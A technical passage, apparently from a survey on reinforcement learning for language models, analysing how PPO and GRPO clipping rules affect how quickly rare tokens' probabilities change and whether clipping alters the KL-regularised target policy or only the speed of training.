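A limit based on probability mass lets one batch change a rare token's probability by a large factor. The table compares the rules for token C, which starts at probability 0.001 and has a tilted target of 0.129. The third column shows the noise that C adds to the surrogate. The last column assumes that every batch samples C and moves it exactly to the limit.

| Rule | Largest ratio in the first batch | C's contribution to the mean squared ratio | Batches to reach the target |
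|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher, 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.0016 | 20 |
| *DCPO*, ε_high = 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 |
| BandPO or DPPO, KL limit of 0.05 | 54 | 2.9 | 2 |
| DPPO, total variation limit of 0.2 | 201 | 40 | 1 |

Under the total variation limit, C could reach its target after a single lucky sample. This is useful if C is the right answer, but the probability of an irrelevant rare word in a lucky answer could rise just as quickly.

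Actual updates are usually much smaller than these limits. If each gradient step raises C's log-probability by 0.04, as in the earlier example, 16 steps raise it by 0.64, which multiplies C's probability by 1.9. To reach 0.201 in one batch, the log-probability would have to rise by 5.3. With an ordinary learning rate, these rules barely limit how far a rare token's probability can rise, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it moves. The limits matter more when training takes hundreds of steps on one batch, as in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, where a very wide clip range led to collapse.

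Developers can also limit the noise separately by capping the weight of each ratio. In their larger runs, Qi and colleagues set this cap at 5 for every method, including DPPO, so a token with a ratio of 50 gets one tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. This choice is in tension with their stability test, in which a cap of 3 made training collapse sooner, although neither of the capped methods in that test had a mask anchored to the sampling policy. The larger runs therefore support the combination of a divergence mask and a capped weight more than they support the mask alone.

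The theory does not determine how wide the limits should be either. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the trust-region bound already guarantees nothing at a total variation of 0.001, and practical thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 are more than a hundred times larger. Developers therefore choose the threshold by experiment, as they do with ε.

A mistaken drop in a token's probability is harder to correct than a mistaken rise. If a useless token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.201, almost every group of 64 samples from that state will contain the token, and later batches can push its probability back down. If a useful token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, only about one group in 1,600 will contain it. Updates to other tokens might still raise its probability, but the token will rarely be sampled and reinforced directly.

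For this reason, the lower limit may need to be set more cautiously than the upper one. Both the total variation rule and the KL rule allow a token's probability to fall from 0.001 almost to zero in one batch. Under *DCPO*, a fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 would take at least seven batches unless an update overshot the limit. Its lower limit also slows the removal of rare mistakes, which may slow early learning. A direct comparison would keep the upper limit wide and vary only the lower one, while tracking accuracy and how often the rarest correct answers still appear.

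## Whether clipping changes the endpoint or only the speed

With a wider clip range, token C of the running example reaches its target in fewer batches. If C would eventually reach the same target with a narrow range, the choice of ε affects only how long training takes. If not, it also affects the final model. For a KL-regularised objective, a short argument supports the view that only the speed changes, but it relies on conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

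### The fixed-point argument

Every ratio is 1 at the start of a batch, so the first gradient is the true gradient of the objective, whatever the clip range. If that gradient isn't zero, the policy changes. Later steps may push some ratios past the clip limits, but clipping only removes the gradient that would push them further in the direction the advantage favors, and the next batch recenters the limits on the updated policy. With exact gradients and small steps, training can therefore stop only where the true gradient is zero.

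The gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability times its penalised advantage, so it is zero at the tilted target, where every penalised advantage is zero. If each token has its own logit, no other policy that gives every token some probability has a zero gradient. Updates are also small close to the target, so the ratios stay inside the clip range and clipping does not change the updates.

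*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) describes a related result for sequences of choices, which Mei and colleagues used in an earlier proof. A policy's shortfall from the best regularised value is proportional to its average KL divergence from the target, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. A policy with no shortfall must therefore match the target at every state it reaches.

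This argument assumes a positive β, exact gradients, unlimited training time, a separate logit for every token, and a penalty with the correct gradient. GRPO's usual penalty has the wrong gradient, so GRPO can settle on a policy other than the tilted target even without clipping.

### What the convergence proofs cover

*Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) proves, under certain assumptions, that a variant of clipped PPO with neural networks approaches the highest possible expected reward. After T iterations, the best policy found so far falls short of that reward by an amount of order 1/√T. The clip range changes only the constant in front of this rate.

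The paper's explanation is that the clip determines how many of an iteration's inner updates take effect, but not the size of each one. The step size, set to 1/√T, controls the rate. With this step size, the clip also stops having an effect in long runs. For example, with ten inner updates, advantages of at most 1 and ε = 0.2, no action in the idealised update could reach either clipping limit once T exceeds about 3,000. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about runs in which clipping continues.

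The first proof also avoids the main difficulty for rare tokens, because the algorithm samples actions uniformly when it improves the policy. An action with probability 0.001 therefore comes up as often as one with probability 0.9. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023), a later version of the work, gives a separate proof for policies stored as a table of probabilities. That proof assumes that the algorithm knows the true advantages and that every action appears infinitely often in every state. Neither proof includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, so the policy converges to one that maximizes reward rather than to the tilted target.

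In *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Jin, Li and Wang (2024) analyse the clipped objective with its probability ratios intact and prove convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) go further, with a result that Park and colleagues describe as a guarantee of global convergence with an explicit rate.

The clip range has a more visible role in the bound that Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive for a policy and critic that learn together. They limit the average squared gradient over a run, again without a penalty towards a reference. Part of their bound doesn't shrink with longer training, and clipping contributes a term proportional to

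κ(1 + 1/δ)²,

where δ is the clip range and κ is the largest KL divergence from the old policy allowed within a batch. At a fixed κ, raising δ from 0.2 to 0.28 lowers this term by about 42%. Su and colleagues caution that it is only an upper bound and that the actual bias need not follow the same pattern.

The term disappears if κ shrinks to zero during training. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) has a similar error term, which grows with the learning rate times the number of gradient steps, divided by ε. In both analyses, the distortion from clipping vanishes when each batch moves the policy very little compared with the clip range. This agrees with the fixed-point argument, which also assumes small steps.

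However, the gradient can be small even when training has not found a rare correct answer. In the running example, the reference model gives the correct answer, C, only once in 1,000 attempts. Because C is so unlikely, the gradient of expected reward at the reference model has a squared length of about 0.0000018, so the model would pass almost any practical test of being nearly stationary.

### One batch, solved exactly

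For a single state, we can solve for the policy that a batch would reach if training optimised the clipped objective fully. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, derives the general solution for equal limits and a KL penalty towards the previous policy. In the first batch, the previous policy is also the reference model. Let w(a) be the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). With infinitely many samples, the objective is the sum over tokens of

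π_ref(a|s) [ min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A) − β w log w ],

and the new probabilities must sum to 1.

Without the clip, raising w by a small amount earns A − β(log w + 1) per unit of reference probability. At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every token, since otherwise moving probability from one token to another would improve the objective. Solving for w gives

w = c exp(A/β),

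where c makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Now suppose that a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has passed the upper limit. The reward term is flat there, so only the penalty matters, and raising w further earns −β(log w + 1). This equals the common value only at w = c. If c is below the limit, the token has gone too far and the optimum is exactly at the limit. The same reasoning applies to negative advantages and the lower limit. The solution is therefore

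- for A > 0: w = min(c exp(A/β), 1 + ε_high)
- for A < 0: w = max(c exp(A/β), 1 − ε_low)

as long as c lies inside the clip range. Liu treats one value of ε, but each limit enters separately, so the derivation also works for clip-higher.

In the running example, with β = 0.2 and both limits at 0.2, c is about 1.005. At the optimum of the first batch, C rises from 0.001 to 0.0012 and A falls from 0.9 to about 0.8998. The lower limit would allow A to reach its target of 0.784 in this batch. But the probability that A loses must go to other tokens, and C can gain only 0.0002, so A cannot reach its target until C has risen further.

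If c falls outside the clip range, the optimum can go past a clip limit. Suppose B and C are both correct. A's negative advantage then lowers its probability to about 0.845, and B and C must gain what A loses. At the optimum, both rise by a factor of 1.55, past the upper limit of 1.2. Liu calls this leaky clipping, and it happens because the clip removes the reward for a further rise but doesn't prevent one.

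After the first batch, the old policy differs from the reference model. If the penalty still uses the original reference, the batch optimum for one-token answers is the tilted target with its ratios to the old policy clipped at the limits and its probabilities rescaled. The probability of C rises by 20% per batch until the target is within the clipping limits, and the next batch reaches it exactly. After that, the best ratio is 1 for every token.

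If the penalty always referred to the previous policy, as in Liu's objective, each batch would sharpen the distribution further, and repeated training would move towards maximum reward instead of stopping at the tilted target.

In longer answers, the advantages depend on what the policy does later, so moving toward a batch's optimum may not move the policy straight toward the target, although the target is still a fixed point.

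### How long a rare answer takes

The earlier counts of 27 batches for C to reach its target, or 20 with clip-higher, hold only if every batch contains C. At first, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain it.

Suppose that each appearance moves C exactly to its limit, or to the target once that is closer, and that nothing else changes its probability. If C currently has probability p, the expected number of visits to the prompt before it next appears is

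1 / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶).

Adding this over the required appearances gives the last column of the table. These figures are calculated from the running example, not measured in a training run.

| ε_high | Appearances needed | Expected visits to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27 | 386 |
| 0.28 | 20 | 294 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 |

Most of the visits are spent waiting for C's first few appearances. With ε_high at 0.2, the first four appearances take an average of 196 visits and only double C's probability. With ε_high at 10, the first appearance takes 63 of the 70 visits. A wider limit can't shorten the wait for the first appearance, because it only helps once the model has sampled C.

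Few runs visit a prompt hundreds of times. With the 17,000 problems and 512 prompts per batch used in *DAPO*, one pass over the data takes about 33 batches, so 386 visits would take nearly 13,000 batches. Over ten visits, C has a 15% chance of appearing at least once.

Real updates can be larger or smaller than the limit. A lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a single step might exceed the limit. If instead each appearance led to one gradient step that raised C's log-probability by 0.04, C would need 122 appearances and about 1,640 visits. None of the three upper limits would then take effect, and the learning rate alone would determine the speed.

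### When a delay becomes permanent

If a run ends before the policy reaches its target, a difference in speed becomes a difference in the final model. After 20 batches that all contain C and move its probability as far as the limit allows, clip-higher would have raised that probability to its target of 0.129, while symmetric limits would have raised it only to 0.038. The two models would differ by nine percentage points in accuracy despite having the same target. Final scores at a fixed number of steps therefore can't show whether the endpoint has changed.

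In principle, missing samples also cause only a delay, because the model never gives C a probability of exactly zero and so will eventually sample it. But the delay grows quickly if C becomes rarer before the model first samples it. If updates to other answers lower its probability to 0.00001, for example, reaching the target with an ε_high of 0.2 would take about 37,500 visits instead of 386, which is longer than any practical run would last.

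Low entropy makes this more likely, because a policy that concentrates on a few answers samples the others less often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ASPO: Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization*, argue that PPO's clip gives positive-advantage tokens the wrong weights. They say these weights cause entropy collapse and premature convergence to local optima, and that their modified clip prevents both. But a modified clip could also give better results because the ordinary run was just slow. Testing this would require continuing the ordinary run for much longer, or restarting it with a wider clip to see whether it recovers.

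The small choice problems used to test trust-region-guided PPO come closer to testing whether clipping changes the endpoint. On these problems, PPO sometimes got stuck on a second-best option that an unclipped policy gradient almost always avoided, so in practice clipping changed the final policy. The PPO policies might have escaped with unlimited training, but only after sampling an option they had almost stopped choosing.

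### When noise moves the endpoint

The fixed-point argument relies on the clip being inactive near the target. But with noisy gradients and several steps per batch, tokens' probability ratios can keep reaching the clipping limits even near the target.

Liu's analysis shows why the clip is sensitive to noise. Suppose a token's advantage is positive in some samples and negative in others. Without a KL penalty or the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, its best ratio is 1 + ε if the average advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative. An average of 0.01 would therefore justify as large a move as an average of 1, so fully optimising each batch could keep changing the policy by large amounts even when little remains to be gained.

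When β is positive, the size of the average advantage matters again. If every token at a state has the same average advantage, Liu's formula gives each one a ratio of 1, however noisy the individual samples are. With an infinitely large batch, noise alone therefore doesn't move the target.

A finite batch doesn't average out the noise. A token that appears once in a batch has either a positive or a negative advantage, so every step on that batch pushes its probability in the same direction. If, by chance, the token's probability ratio reaches the upper limit in half the batches and the lower limit in the other half, its log-probability falls by an average of 0.020 per batch when the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. With clip-higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28, it rises by an average of 0.012.

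The KL penalty opposes this drift but may not cancel it. As an illustration, if the penalty removes a tenth of any gap between the token's log-probability and its target in each batch, the token settles about 18% below its target with symmetric limits and about 13% above it with clip-higher. In this case the clip has changed the endpoint, and longer training at the same settings wouldn't correct it. A smaller learning rate would, once the random movements became too small to reach the limits.

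This kind of drift occurs in language models. Clipping lowered entropy in random-reward experiments by Park and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. With true rewards, the learning signal may outweigh the drift for most of the run, then weaken as the policy approaches its optimum. The experiments don't show how far from the optimum the drift would leave the policy.

Errors in the critic can add to the problem. Su and colleagues measured how critic error affected the clipped gradient in a toy task with eight steps per episode. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect. With 64, critic error affected the clipped gradient about five times as much when the critic learned slowly as when it learned quickly. GRPO has no critic, but its group average is also a noisy estimate when the group is small.

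### The penalty between appearances

GRPO's KL penalty still acts on tokens whose reward gradient the clip has blocked, but if the algorithm calculates the penalty only from sampled tokens, it does little to pull C back during the many batches that don't contain C. With separate logits, samples of A and B supply only a fraction p of the expected pull on C, where p is C's probability. At p = 0.05, they supply 5% of the pull and C's own samples supply the other 95%.

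An implementation that calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary applies the penalty to C in every batch. This doesn't necessarily change the endpoint either, because C's updates from the reward are rare but large, and at the target they balance the penalty on average.

The balance changes if the clip removes some of the reward gradient but none of the penalty gradient. If the clip cancels a tenth of the reward gradient on average near the target, training behaves as if β were 0.222 instead of 0.2, and C settles at about 0.083 instead of 0.129. A small amount of clipping can therefore have a large effect on a rare answer, because the target depends exponentially on β. If the penalty is part of the reward, the mask removes both together, so the balance stays the same.

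### Shared parameters

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible states, so it usually can't match the tilted target in every state, and training can at best approximate it. The objective may have several stationary points, some better than others. The clip can influence which of these training approaches, because it determines which examples shape the early updates.

Sharing parameters can also help rare answers. If C depends on a method that works for many prompts, success on those prompts may raise C's probability before the model samples C. The count of 386 visits would then be far too pessimistic. But updates to unrelated answers can also lower C's probability, and the clip can't prevent this in batches that don't contain C.

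There is no general theoretical answer to whether clipping changes the endpoint when parameters are shared. If the first gradient of each batch is exact and the steps are small, clipping can't make training converge to a point where the true gradient isn't zero. But it can change the path training takes, and different paths may lead to different endpoints. One could test this by training the same model with several clip ranges until the learning rate is almost zero, then comparing the objective values and the models' answers.

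### When several policies are optimal

Without a KL penalty, clipping can change the endpoint even with exact gradients and separate logits. Suppose again that B and C are both correct. The objective then doesn't determine how they share the probability, so the filtered model's split of 0.99 to 0.01 is only one of the optimal splits.

The table compares three idealised update rules, all starting from the reference model. Again, the figures come from calculation and not from training runs.

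| Update rule | Final B | Final C |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers rise by the same factor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each correct answer gains 0.05 of probability per batch | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary gradient steps on expected reward, no clip | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Under the first rule, each update moves the probability ratios of both answers to the same limit. This preserves the answers' relative probabilities, so training ends at the filtered model for any value of ε_high, provided it is the same for both answers. Changing ε_high affects only how quickly training gets there.

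The second rule describes updates that move as much probability mass as a limit allows, as with the total variation limits in *BandPO* and DPPO. After nine batches, the model is always correct, but C has nearly half the probability. Such a limit can make the final answers much more varied than the filtered model's. The extra variety is desirable if C was rare because it is an unusual and valuable method, but not if it is a clumsy answer that happens to pass the checker.

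Ordinary gradient steps favour the more common correct answer, B, because the gradient on each logit is proportional to the token's probability. B gains so much faster than the rarer correct answer, C, that C loses probability. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, C has fallen from 0.001 to about 0.00034, whereas the filtered model would give it 0.01. This calculation uses no clipping, so clipping can't be the only reason that training loses rare correct answers.

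Clipping these steps would block some of the increases in B's probability and some of the decreases in A's. This would change how B and C share the probability, and no term in the objective would correct the difference later. Many recent systems set β to zero, so their endpoint depends on the training path even when every run reaches full accuracy. A positive β removes the tie between these endpoints because the tilted target then specifies the probability of every answer.

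### Fitted performance ceilings

Experiments on real models can separate speed from final performance by fitting a curve to the whole run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate as

R = R₀ + (R_∞ − R₀) / (1 + (M/x)^k),

where x is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_∞ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k determines how steeply the curve rises.

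A single score can't separate these quantities. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have k = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 53.3% and reaches half its gain after 1,000. Both score 46.7% after 4,000 GPU-hours, but the slower method will score higher with further training. Fitting their full curves can distinguish them.

The paper finds that training methods have different performance ceilings, which the type of loss and the batch size can shift. Several other common changes, including to how training normalises advantages or averages the loss, mostly affect efficiency. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and its recipe adopts CISPO, the method from *MiniMax-M1* that caps each ratio's weight without masking any tokens.

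This is evidence against the idea that every reasonable loss leads to the same performance with enough training. It is less specific evidence about clipping, because CISPO differs from ordinary clipping both in which gradients it keeps and in how far it lets the policy move. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the width of the clip range. Attributing a change in the performance ceiling to the clip range would require runs that use the same loss with different values of ε_low or ε_high.

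A fitted ceiling is also an extrapolation. Curves fitted to the early part of the paper's runs closely matched the later results, which makes the fits useful for planning but doesn't rule out very slow progress beyond the end of the runs. If the remaining gains depend on answers like C, which may need hundreds of visits, the curve can flatten long before the policy stops changing.

Equal ceilings would not show that clipping left the endpoint unchanged, because the ceiling describes only the pass rate. In the example with two correct answers, all three update rules have a ceiling of 100% but end with very different policies.

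### Measuring the distance to the target

The most direct test would vary the clip range and measure how far each trained policy is from its tilted target. The experiments on clip-higher, entropy, data reuse and adaptive limits report accuracy, reward and entropy, but not this distance. The simulations by Gao and colleagues come closest, but they compare clipped updates with a policy predicted for group-dependent rewards, not with the tilted target.

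For rewards of 0 or 1, the distance is possible to estimate. Rearranging the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) gives

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − E[r]/β + KL(π‖π_ref).

The last two terms come from answers sampled from the trained model, using their rewards and their probabilities under the trained and reference models. Z depends only on β and the reference model's success rate, which can be estimated by sampling the reference model.

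In the running example, a policy that has raised C to 0.038 and lowered A and B in proportion has a divergence of 0.049 from the target. Estimating this divergence would take many samples. Of 10,000 answers from the reference model, only about ten would be correct, and the resulting uncertainty in log Z would be about 0.04, almost as large as the divergence. With 100,000 answers, the uncertainty would be about 0.013. Prompts on which the reference model succeeds more often would need far fewer samples.

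This divergence is also a poor measure of what happens to very rare answers. If the target gives an answer a probability of 1% and the trained policy gives it zero, the divergence can be as small as 0.01. A test should therefore also track the probabilities of a fixed set of rare correct answers, which the reference model could generate before training.

The comparison would be easier on short tasks with a small vocabulary, where a program could list every answer and calculate the target exactly. Researchers could train with several clip ranges, use a penalty with the correct gradient, and lower the learning rate until the policies stopped changing. If all the policies approached the target, the clip range would have affected only the speed in that setting. If they settled at different distances from it, repeating the runs with larger batches and with one step per batch would show whether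 noise near the clipping limits was the cause.
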